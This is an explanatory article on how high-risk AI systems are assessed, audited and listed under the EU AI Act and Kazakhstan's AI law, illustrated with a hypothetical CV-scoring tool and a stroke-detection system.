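# Audits and conformity assessment as a condition for listing high-risk AI systems, and what audit reports can establish

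## What conformity assessment, audit and listing are

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether something meets requirements set in advance. Manufacturers of machinery, toys and medical devices have been subject to it for decades, and lawmakers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must assess a high-risk AI system, or have an outside body assess it, before selling it. Kazakhstan keeps a list of trusted high-risk systems and requires an audit for entry. Other companies buy certificates that no law requires. In all of these arrangements, one party examines a system and records a result, and people who did not see the examination rely on that result.

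A high-risk AI system is one that a law classifies as a system that could cause serious harm, and each law draws the class differently. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes software that sorts job applicants' CVs among the EU's high-risk uses. Suppose a software firm builds a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain uses the scores to decide whom to interview. Under the Act's definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the firm is the provider because it develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The chain is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The provider sets the tool's "intended purpose" in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If those describe a tool for filling shop-floor jobs, shop-floor hiring is the use an assessor has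 to consider. The EU's rules for such tools apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

### Who does the assessing

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary by two international standards organisations. It defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils a "specified requirement", which is any need or expectation that somebody has stated, in detail or in general terms. An assessment can also find that the object does not fulfil the requirement. The object can be a product, a service, a person, a claim or a whole organisation.

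When the software firm's own staff check the CV tool against the requirements, the assessment is first-party. EU law calls a conformity assessment that the provider does alone "internal control". When the supermarket chain tries the tool on last year's applicants before signing a contract, the assessment is second-party, because the chain has a user's interest in the result. In a third-party audit, a body that neither made the tool nor is buying it examines it against stated criteria. A notified body is a third party that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

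ISO/IEC count an assessment by an outside consultant as first-party if the consultant works on the provider's behalf and under its control. They group regulators who enforce consumer protection law with buyers, as representatives of the users' interest. They also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An auditing firm could be independent of the provider and still be less impartial because it hopes for a second contract.

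Outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, give two reasons: organisations do such audits in different ways, and they rarely tell anyone outside what they found. That is a point about trust more than about quality, as the provider's own engineers may well know the tool better than any visitor could. It matters for the CV tool all the same, because EU law asks for no outside assessor there. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, which sets the procedures, providers of hiring tools follow internal control. (Verma and colleagues include employment among the fields where notified bodies evaluate systems before deployment; the text of the Act does not bear this out.)

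### Tests, audits, certificates and accreditation

People use these words almost interchangeably in ordinary speech. The table puts their ISO/IEC glossary definitions in simpler words and gives an invented example of each.

| Term | Meaning | With the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure | A laboratory submits pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name and measures the gap in scores |
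| Inspection | Examining the object and judging whether it conforms, if need be by professional judgement | An expert watches recruiters at work and judges whether they can overrule a score |
| Audit | Gathering information about the object and evaluating it objectively against requirements fixed in advance | An auditor reads the test results, the design documents and the complaints file, and compares them with the criteria |
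| Declaration | A first party's statement that the object fulfils the requirements | The software firm signs a statement about its own tool |
| Certification | A third party's statement to the same effect | A certification body issues a certificate for the tool |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent | A national accreditation body vouches for the certification body |
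| Surveillance | Repeating the assessment so that the statement stays valid | The certification body comes back after a year |

A test typically produces a measurement. For example, the laboratory might find that CVs with women's names score 1.5 points lower on average. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on the audit criteria, which are the requirements the auditor judges the system or organisation against. The auditor's stated conclusion is the audit opinion, which may be positive, positive with comments, or negative. It comes with a level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the auditor's work is meant to support. "Reasonable" assurance is higher than "limited" assurance, but neither means certainty.

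Criteria often come from standards. In the EU, a harmonised standard is a European standard made at the Commission's request. Once its reference is in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page says that ISO itself issues no certificates, so a company with an "ISO certificate" got it from another body. Accreditation checks whether that body is competent. ISO names the Global Accreditation Cooperation as the international authority for accreditation, which has taken over the roles of the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation.

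Before relying on a certificate, a buyer has to know what it covers. Many certificates cover a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work. Such a certificate for the software firm would show that the firm has, say, a procedure for handling complaints about bias, but not how the CV tool scores applicants.

The glossary also distinguishes verification from validation, a difference that affects every use of an audit report. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that the tool gave men and women equal scores on last year's applications, but can at best find it plausible that the tool will do so for next year's applicants in a different chain, who are the ones the supermarket cares about. ISO/IEC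 add that a statement of conformity does not in itself provide any contractual or other legal guarantee.

### Three kinds of list

Listing means entering a system in a register, catalogue or list that others consult before they buy or use the system. How much they can rely on an entry depends on who decided to list the system, and on what grounds.

Some lists, such as the EU's database of high-risk AI systems, record what providers declare. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires the software firm to register itself and its CV tool before the tool goes on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the firm enters the data itself, and the public can read most of the database. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out what the firm must supply, including the tool's name and intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, the instructions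 for use and a copy of the firm's own declaration of conformity. The firm must supply a notified body's certificate only "where applicable", and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database mention one only for biometric systems. Otherwise the provider proves its identity, fills in an online form and attaches its documents.

Neither article requires an official to approve the tool before it is entered in the database. Providers must also register systems in the Act's high-risk fields that they have concluded are not high-risk. Lawmakers kept that duty when they amended the Act in 2026, though they shortened the form; a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legislation site, describes such registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". One field of the form gives the system's status, which can be "recalled". A supermarket manager who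 finds the CV tool in the database therefore learns who is responsible for it and what that firm has declared, but the entry doesn't show that anyone else has examined it.

For a list of systems allowed on a market, by contrast, an authority examines each application and decides whether to approve it, and a product that is not on the list may not be sold. Registers of authorised medicines work this way. If CV tools needed such an authorisation, an entry would mean that an authority had judged the tool fit for sale for a stated purpose, not that it was better than its competitors, which would all have met the same requirements. Entries in the EU database come from the provider's own filing rather than an authority's decision, although selling an unregistered high-risk system is also illegal.

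The third kind is a list of systems that its keeper recommends as trusted, such as Kazakhstan's. If the list is purely advisory, a system can still be sold without being on it, and it may be missing only because the provider never applied. Being on the list means more than being in a register, because the keeper is vouching for the system. Mistakes also harm different people. If an authority wrongly leaves a sound CV tool off a list of permitted products, the provider loses its market, whereas if the keeper of a trusted list wrongly includes a faulty one, employers may skip checks they would otherwise have run, to the detriment of job applicants.

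### Why assess before sale

Product safety law could in principle leave all this to the courts, letting firms sell what they like and making them pay for the harm their products cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: how much the authorities know about the risk compared with the private parties, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, how likely that party is to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

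Liability is weaker when a provider cannot pay in full or might escape suit. If a fault causes harm *h*, the provider can pay at most *w*, and the chance of a successful claim is *s*, then the provider's expected payment is *s* times the smaller of *h* and *w*. Suppose a fault in the CV tool costs rejected applicants €2 million in lost wages, the software firm has €500,000, and the chance of a successful claim is one in ten. The expected payment is €50,000. A firm that considered only its own costs would spend no more than that to prevent a loss forty times as large. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) covers the shortfall from limited assets alone. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what it owes.

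With hiring software, the weak point is probably *s*, because a rejected applicant sees an email but no score. The European Commission uses hiring to illustrate how hard it can be to tell whether an AI system has treated someone unfairly, since nobody may be able to find out why it made its decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for general-purpose AI, where victims struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval rules for the most advanced AI models, concludes that the possible harms are too well hidden for liability to make developers bear the full risk.

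A check before sale doesn't depend on a victim knowing what happened. It can also stop a fault before it spreads, which matters a lot when one piece of software scores applicants for hundreds of employers. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports the same argument from legal scholars, who favour early regulation because it may prevent harms for which a court could only award compensation. It adds that AI harms, like harms to privacy and public health, may stay latent for some time.

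Shavell's other two factors can favour the courts. Providers pay for a check on every product, including harmless ones, while a court sits only when somebody sues. The regulator also usually knows less about the risk than the firm does. Shavell's companion article, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that because of this gap in knowledge, regulation alone does not reduce risk to the right level. It found that liability alone does not either, and that using both is generally best. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that even sophisticated checks before release cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only once people use a system. This problem seems most serious for systems that keep changing or have no fixed purpose. A CV scorer with one job is an easier case, but an assessor still might not foresee that busy recruiters will stop opening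 any CV with a score below 50.

### From a positive report to a listing

An authority that lists the CV tool because its audit was positive is drawing an inference. A positive report justifies listing only if:

1. the criteria cover the harms that matter;
2. the tests were strong enough;
3. the audited system is the one that people will use;
4. the auditor was able to find faults and willing to report them.

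Each condition can fail while the other three hold. The criteria might require equal scores for men and women but not cover applicants who spent some years caring for a relative, so a tool that marks those applicants down could pass an honest assessment. Or the criteria might be right, but the laboratory might have tested the tool on 200 CVs, too few to reveal a gap that would affect thousands of people among a million applicants.

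The third condition may fail if the system, or the way it is used, differs from what was audited. The software firm may retrain its model in March, after a January audit. EU law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after market entry that the provider had not planned for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The deployer can also change the results without changing the software, for instance by rejecting everyone below 80 when the auditor examined a cut-off of 60. The auditor's ability depends on skill and on access to the model, the data and the records. The auditor's willingness may be weaker if the provider pays for the audit.

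How much these four conditions matter depends on the kind of list. An entry in a register of declarations records only that the provider has declared something, which can be true even if all four conditions fail. An authority that permits a sale because of an audit, or recommends a system as trusted, needs all four to hold.

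## Government lists that require an audit: the case of Kazakhstan

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the legal basis for the lists of trusted high-risk systems and for the audit that applicants need. The law is dated 17 November 2025 and took effect on 18 January 2026. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026), by two lawyers at the AEQUITAS law firm, describes it as the first law specifically on AI in the Eurasian Economic Union, a bloc of five post-Soviet states.

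The law gives most duties to a system's "owner" or "holder". A holder possesses the system but may not own it. Neither term matches the EU's "provider" or "deployer". Khamidullina and Greshnikov object that the law doesn't define "developer", which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for what when a foreign company supplies the model, a local firm builds a product on it and a third company runs the product.

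### How a system comes to count as high-risk

Article 17 sorts AI systems by what could happen if they broke down or stopped working. A system is minimal-risk if its users would barely notice. It is medium-risk if the failure could make users' work less effective, or cause them moral harm or material damage. It is high-risk if the failure could lead to an emergency, or do significant damage to defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives, among other things. Owners choose the class under the government's general rules for classifying information technology, and Article 17 does not require an official to confirm their choice.

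This gives quite different results from the EU's approach. If the CV-scoring tool went down for a week, the supermarket's recruiters would have to read applications by hand, which sounds like medium risk. European lawmakers are worried about a tool that runs normally but marks some applicants down unfairly. Biased scores are not a disruption on the natural reading, though an owner could perhaps argue that they are. If the CV tool is rated medium risk, it would be ineligible for a list of trusted high-risk systems, however well it did in an audit.

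A medical system is a better candidate. The Times of Central Asia's *AI Regulation* page describes Cerebra, a Kazakh system that looks for signs of stroke in brain CT scans. Seventeen stroke centres use it, and it has analysed scans from more than 23,500 patients since September 2025. If it failed, it could delay a patient's treatment, so its owner could plausibly call it high-risk.

Owners have reasons to choose either the high-risk class or a lower one. An owner who wants the trusted label has to choose the high class, but one who wants less paperwork will prefer a lower class, because the amount of documentation the law requires depends on how much the system affects people's safety and rights. Fines also favour a lower class, though only slightly. According to the accounting firm EY, the owner of a high-risk system faces a fine if poor risk management leads to harm, which for a large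 company is about $850 the first time and $1,700 for a repeat within a year.

### From application to publication

Under Article 19, the agency responsible for each industry compiles that industry's list, and the ministry in charge of AI sets the procedure. The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies the ministry's rules for these lists as Order No. 196/NҚ of 10 April 2026. Two short summaries, CADE's *Kazakhstan introduces audit requirement for high-risk AI systems* and Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan introduces mandatory audits for high-risk AI systems*, describe the listing procedure without giving the order's number. It runs as follows:

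1. The owner has the system audited and obtains a positive conclusion.
2. The owner applies to the agency for its sector, attaching the audit conclusion and documents that confirm its intellectual property rights.
3. The agency has ten working days to review the application. It looks at the system's purpose and functionality and at whether the required documents are there.
4. If the system meets the criteria, the agency adds it to the list and publishes the entry on its website within five working days.
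5. If the agency finds gaps or inconsistencies, it notifies the owner, who may correct the documents and submit them again. The second round has a shorter deadline.

An owner with complete documents could therefore go from application to publication in three weeks. Ten working days is enough time to read a file, but probably not to collect several thousand brain scans and test a stroke detector on them, and neither summary mentions any testing by the agency. The agency is therefore relying on the auditor for any information about how the system behaves.

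The intellectual property documents help to show that the applicant is entitled to offer the software, which a hospital would want to know before signing a contract, but they are not evidence that the software is safe.

Article 19 requires only that applicants carry out an audit. The listing rules add that the audit's conclusion must be positive, but neither the AI law nor the two summaries specify how good a system must be to receive a positive conclusion. The summaries also don't cover whether an entry expires or whether an owner must repeat the audit after changing the system. CADE reports that agencies will update the lists as systems evolve, but an agency could edit an entry without asking for a new audit. Neither summary names any system that an agency has listed.

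### Who has to have an audit

Published accounts of the law differ on whether the audit requirement covers all high-risk systems. The Digital Watch headline refers to mandatory audits for high-risk systems in general, although the article's text connects the audits to the lists. Mondaq's *AI Regulation and the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence in Kazakhstan* describes high-risk systems in general as subject to both audits and inclusion in "monitored lists". According to EY and the legal guide Legal 500, the requirement applies only to owners who apply for a place on a trusted list.

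The text of the law supports the narrower reading. Article 19(2) puts the audit duty on owners and holders "applying for inclusion" of their systems, and no article requires anyone to apply. Article 15, which sets out what all owners must do, covers risk management, security, documentation and user support but does not mention audits. Article 18 requires owners to review their systems' risks at least once a year, but they can do this themselves. EY does not list running a high-risk system without an audit as an offence. The two offences it lists are failing to tell users about synthetic content and mismanaging a high-risk system so that harm results.

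So the audit is a condition for a benefit. The AI law does not bar an unlisted stroke detector from hospitals, and CADE probably overstates the lists' role when it describes them as covering systems "considered suitable for deployment". Under Article 19, the lists have the softer purpose of ensuring trust and spreading good practice within an industry. If fines are as low as EY reports, the main reason to apply is probably commercial, since a hospital or bank may prefer a supplier that a government agency has endorsed.

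Critical infrastructure might be an exception. Khamidullina and Greshnikov write that the law requires specialised auditors to audit high-risk systems classed as critical information and communications infrastructure. But the relevant paragraph of Article 17 does not contain the word "audit". It treats such systems, along with high-risk systems that generate official electronic records, as state systems "in terms of compliance with information security requirements". Other Kazakh legislation sets those requirements and may well mandate an audit or a security test; Khamidullina and Greshnikov mention compliance testing under it. Any such duty would apply whether or not the owner wants to be listed, and it would concern information security. For example, an audit could show that outsiders cannot break into a power company's load-forecasting system without showing whether the forecasts are accurate.

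### What the auditor has to check

The first part of Article 20 requires audits of AI systems to follow the rules for auditing information systems, which apply to software in general. The second part adds two checks specific to AI: the quality and lawfulness of the training data, and whether the system has any prohibited functions.

It is not clear which general rules now apply. EY cites Order No. 263 of the Minister of Information and Communications, dated 13 June 2018, and says that private auditors carry out the audits. Kazakhstan has since overhauled its digital legislation. A law of 9 January 2026 removed the article on the responsible ministry's powers from the older Law on Informatization, according to zakonpravo.kz's *Article 7. Competence of the authorized body of the Law On Informatization*, and Mondaq says a new Digital Code starts to apply in July 2026. If the 2018 order depended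 on the old article, the ministry has probably replaced it or will have to.

Parliament has also amended the AI law. Notes in the Republic of Kazakhstan's official text show that a law of 24 June 2026 changes the paragraphs on risk classes in Article 17 and audit rules in Article 20, starting sixty days after publication. This account follows the original wording of both. Every provision marked for amendment uses a term such as "informatization object" or "information system", so the changes may do little more than match the vocabulary to the new code. The notes mark no change to the two added checks or to Article 19.

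The check on training data is partly legal, with fairly definite rules. Under Article 23, for example, a developer may not train a model on a copyrighted work if the rights holder has forbidden it in machine-readable form. An auditor can look for such notices in the data sources and ask on what basis a hospital handed over its patients' scans. Data quality is harder to judge. Article 10 mentions "high-quality and representative data sets" and Article 27 requires those who supply data to ensure that it is relevant, but neither sets a threshold.

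Article 20 is also hard to apply when a firm builds its system on another company's model. The law defines an AI system as something that runs on one or more AI models, and Article 20 covers the data used to train those models. Suppose a firm in Almaty builds an assistant for hospital doctors on a language model rented from an American company. The firm can show the auditor the few thousand medical records it used to adapt the model, but it has never seen most of the data used to train the original model. Article 20 makes no exception for this case. The auditor would have to refuse a positive conclusion, rely on whatever the American company has published, or assess only the firm's own data. The meaning of a positive conclusion would depend on this choice, so a buyer would need to know which one the auditor had made.

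The second check concerns the seven functions that Article 17 prohibits. They include manipulating people by subconscious methods, exploiting the vulnerability of someone who is old or disabled, processing personal data unlawfully, and sorting people by biometric data to discriminate against them. An auditor can check for some of these by examining the software, but others depend on how people use it. For instance, working out a person's emotions is generally prohibited only without that person's consent, and an auditor cannot tell from the code whether a call centre asks its customers for consent.

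Neither check covers accuracy. Two developers could train stroke detectors on the same lawful and carefully labelled scans, but one detector could miss 5 strokes in every 100 and the other 20 because its developer chose a worse design. If neither had a prohibited function, both would pass the two added checks, and an agency could list both as trusted.

Similarly, Article 6 forbids AI systems to discriminate on grounds including gender, nationality, language and place of residence, but Article 20 does not tell the auditor to assess compliance with it. A stroke detector that works less well for women has no prohibited function, because the ban on discriminatory sorting concerns conclusions drawn from biometric data. An auditor checking whether the training data is "representative" might notice that it contains few women. That would be a useful warning but only indirect evidence of bias, because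 a model can do worse for one group even when the data includes many of its members.

The general rules for information systems could in principle fill both gaps, but the published descriptions of the audit contain little evidence that they do. Khamidullina and Greshnikov say that the audit for listing assesses information security and the quality and lawfulness of training data. They do not mention error rates or differences in performance between groups of people. An individual auditor may still test for these things. A hospital could find out whether the auditor did so only by reading the report, and neither summary of the listing procedure mentions agencies publishing audit reports along with the lists.

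### What the audit adds to the owner's word

If Kazakhstan had relied on declarations alone, as the EU does for its database, the owner of a stroke detector would state that its training scans were lawfully obtained and that the software has no prohibited functions. A hospital would have to trust both statements.

The audit makes a difference on those two points. Hospitals and patients cannot trace where a company got its scans, and the company has a motive to be vague about it. An auditor with access to the records can check. The AI law does not itself say that the auditor must come from outside the company, but EY's reference to private auditors suggests an outsider, and Legal 500 likewise describes audits by qualified persons or organisations. If the auditor is competent and honest, a hospital has good reason to believe that a listed system's data is lawful.

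The audit may add nothing to what a hospital knows about how many strokes the system misses, which is what matters most to a stroke patient. The hospital learns only that the owner considers the system high-risk, that an auditor reached a positive conclusion about its data and functions, and that an official found the file in order. The word "trusted" could easily lead a busy manager to assume that somebody has measured how often the system misses a stroke.

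Medical AI may get separate rules. A bill that would set safety requirements for it passed its first reading in parliament on 25 November 2026, The Times of Central Asia reports. Under the bill, doctors would remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment. More than 700 healthcare facilities in Kazakhstan already use AI. If the final law sets minimum standards of accuracy, auditors could test against them, and a place on the health list would be much stronger evidence that a system is accurate. For now, a hospital that finds a stroke detector on the list should still ask the owner for its error rates and test the system on some of the hospital's own past scans.

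## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Most providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU carry out the required conformity assessment themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 AI Act before most of its high-risk rules started to apply. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the additions and deletions marked.

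The procedure depends on the system. The CV-scoring tool goes through internal control. A face recognition system for a football stadium needs a notified body unless its maker has followed harmonised standards in full. A stroke detector goes through the EU's procedure for medical devices, with the AI requirements added.

### Two routes to "high-risk"

Article 6 classifies a system as high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

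The first condition of the product route is that the AI system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product. The second is that the same law requires a third-party conformity assessment for the product. Section A of Annex I includes the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. A stroke detector meets both conditions because it is itself a medical device, and software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into a class that a notified body must assess.

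The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift does not count, unless a malfunction could hurt someone. The amendments also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which contains products such as cars, trains and aircraft. The Act's requirements don't apply directly to Section B products. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

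The other route depends on how the system is used. Annex III lists eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses it names within each field count. Under employment, it names software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, which covers the CV tool. Under biometrics, it names remote identification, which means identifying people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The stadium system does this when it searches the crowd for banned fans. Annex III excludes verification, such as a gate that only checks whether a traveller's face matches their passport photo.

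A system in one of the eight fields can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
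- it prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A program that converts CVs into a uniform layout could qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption from high-risk classification, but a tool that scores applicants almost certainly could not. The exemption excludes any system that profiles people, and predicting how well an applicant would do a job is a standard example of profiling. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must record its reasons before selling the system.

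### What the assessor has to check

Once a system is high-risk, the same requirements apply whichever route it took, with some room for adjustment in the case of products.

| Provision | What it requires | What that could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life, covering intended use and foreseeable misuse | The firm considers what happens if recruiters stop reading CVs with low scores |
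| Article 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible, and checks for bias | The firm examines whether its records of past hiring favour men |
| Article 11 | Technical documentation | A file describes the design, the data, the tests and their results |
| Article 12 | Automatic logs | The tool records events that would help to trace a faulty score |
| Article 13 | Instructions that let deployers interpret the output | The supermarket learns how accurate the scores are and where they are unreliable |
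| Article 14 | Effective human oversight | A recruiter can disregard or reverse a score |
| Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Hidden text in a CV does not raise its score |
| Article 17 | A quality management system | The firm has written procedures for testing, design changes and incidents |

This list is much broader than the two AI-specific checks in Kazakhstan's audit, and it includes accuracy. But none of these articles sets a numerical threshold. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds that are set in advance and suit the intended purpose, and the provider chooses them. One software firm might accept an average gap of one point between men's and women's scores while another accepts a gap of three, and each could find its own tool compliant. An outside assessor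 could at least ask the second firm to justify its choice.

Testing for some kinds of bias requires data about ethnicity, health or religion, which EU law otherwise restricts tightly. The new Article 4a lets providers use such data to find and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, is not enough. Providers must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Without this permission, a firm asked to test for ethnic bias could answer that it had no lawful way to do so.

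The Act also addresses high-risk systems built on another company's model, a case that Kazakhstan's audit rules leave open. Under Article 25, a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching this duty. It is less clear whether such an agreement would give an assessor access to the supplier's training data.

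### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI, which sets out internal control, is very short. The software firm has to:

1. verify that its quality management system meets Article 17;
2. examine the technical documentation and judge whether the CV tool meets the requirements in the Act;
3. verify that the way it designed and developed the tool, and its arrangements for monitoring the tool after sale, are consistent with the documentation.

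In the second step, for example, a compliance officer might read that women scored 1.5 points lower on average and decide whether that gap is within the firm's threshold. The third step guards against a file that describes a more orderly process than the engineers followed.

Annex VI requires neither a reviewer from outside the development team nor a separate assessment report. A firm could follow the annex's three steps carefully, by having a second team repeat the tests, or carelessly, by having the lead engineer read through the file. The firm must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities if they ask.

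Article 43 prescribes internal control for every Annex III field except biometrics. A firm can also hire an outside auditor or have its management system certified to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but neither replaces internal control.

### When a notified body takes over

Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body.

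Suppose the maker of the stadium system has to do that. Annex VII then sets out this procedure:

1. The maker applies to a notified body, submits its documentation and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another body.
2. The body assesses the quality management system against Article 17.
3. The body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, limited to what it needs for the task. The maker can provide this access remotely.
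4. If the evidence is too thin, the body can demand more of it or have the maker run further tests. If the maker's tests do not satisfy the body, the body carries out adequate tests itself.
5. The body can gain access to the model, including its parameters, but only if it makes a reasoned request after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property continue to apply.
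6. The body issues a certificate or refuses one and gives detailed reasons. If the training data fell short, the maker has to retrain the system before applying again.
7. After approval, the body audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again.

The third and fourth steps let the body check much more than a reader of the maker's declaration can. Suppose the maker tests the system on photographs of 10,000 people and reports that it wrongly flags one visitor in a thousand. The notified body could open the test data, find that only 150 of those people were over seventy, and insist on a larger sample of older faces. For this it needs the data and a working copy of the software, but not the model's parameters. The limits on the fifth step would matter more if the body suspected a fault that appears only with rare inputs, which ordinary tests could easily miss.

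Annex VII leaves much to the notified body's judgement and does not require it to run its own tests if it finds the maker's tests satisfactory. Two stadium systems could therefore hold the same type of certificate even if one body tested thoroughly and the other mostly read documents.

Providers can shop around for a lenient notified body, but two rules make this harder. One is the declaration in the first step. The other is Article 45, which requires notified bodies to tell the national authority and one another about certificates they have refused.

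The provider can normally choose its notified body, with two exceptions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body. Under a new rule adopted by the European Parliament and Council, the Commission, through its AI Office, assesses certain high-risk systems that need a third-party assessment before sale. These are mainly systems built into very large online platforms or search engines, and systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This second category excludes medical devices and other Annex I products.

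A company that built its face recognition software on its own general-purpose model would therefore apply to the Commission, which has to entrust the assessment to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task immediately if it performs badly. The company still pays the notified body directly, but it no longer seems to choose its assessor. That is probably the more valuable half of the change, because a body that wants more of this work has to keep the Commission satisfied.

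### Medical devices and other products

Under Article 43(3), the maker of the stroke detector follows the conformity assessment that medical device law already prescribes, with no separate AI procedure. The requirements in the table above become part of that assessment, and the notified body for the device also has the Annex VII powers over data, tests and models. The 2026 amendments made clear that the notified body must also assess the maker's quality management system under Article 17. The maker can include this system in the one it already runs for its devices.

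Some systems are high-risk by both routes. Software that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first is on the Annex III list and can also be a medical device. In that case, the device procedure applies.

Not every high-risk system under Annex I needs a notified body, although summaries of the Act often state that it does. The stroke detector needs one because medical device law requires it, not because the AI Act does. Some product laws, such as EU toy law, let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards in full choose between going to a notified body and assessing the product itself. Recital 20 of the 2026 regulation explains that Article 6(1) does not take this choice away, and the amended Article 43(3) adds that manufacturers need not choose a third party "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system as a safety component".

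However, a toy maker can use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. The only harmonised standard under the Act so far is about quality management. It does not cover accuracy, data or human oversight, so neither the toy maker nor the maker of the stadium system can currently use self-assessment.

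The AI requirements for products may also shrink. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. The EU is also revising its medical device law. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members would earn money from those checks, so the warning should be read with caution, but this doesn't make it wrong.

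### Certificate, declaration, CE marking and database

If a notified body approves the stadium system, it issues a certificate that identifies the provider and the system and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. The certificate is valid for a limited period. The CV tool gets no certificate because no outside body has examined it.

Every provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47. In it, the provider names the system, states that it complies with the Act, and lists the standards used and any notified body involved. The provider takes responsibility for compliance by signing, even if a notified body has approved the system. A product that falls under several EU laws, such as the stroke detector, needs only one declaration for all of them.

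The provider then applies the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. For software that customers only download or use online, Article 48 provides for a digital marking. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters. A supermarket manager who sees "CE" without a number on the CV tool can therefore tell that the software firm assessed the tool itself.

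Article 46 lets a national authority allow a system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete, for a limited period and for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The assessment must continue in the meantime.

Registration in the EU database is the last step before sale, but it applies only to Annex III systems. The entries for the CV tool and the stadium system are public. A face recognition system for the police goes into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally. The stroke detector does not have to be registered, because Article 49 does not cover systems that are high-risk only through Annex I. A hospital therefore cannot tell from its absence in the database whether it is legal or safe.

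The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form for systems exempted under Article 6(3). The provider no longer has to summarise why it considers the system not high-risk or list the countries where it sells the system, but it must still state which of the four descriptions it relies on. So a journalist could see that a firm calls its hiring software "preparatory" but not why. National authorities can ask for the full reasoning. The European Parliament and Council defend the shorter form as more proportionate. It does save firms some work, but not much, because they must still write down their reasons.

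### Late standards and too few assessors

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the CV tool and the stadium system, and to 2 August 2028 for systems on the product route. They said this was mainly because the standards and the national authorities meant to run the conformity assessment system were behind schedule.

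Even after those dates, many systems in use will never have had an assessment. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. A stadium system that first went on sale in November 2027 could still be on sale unassessed in 2032. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For several years, a missing certificate or CE marking could therefore mean that a system is old, not that its provider has broken the law. The rule also gives providers an incentive to sell a first unit before the deadline.

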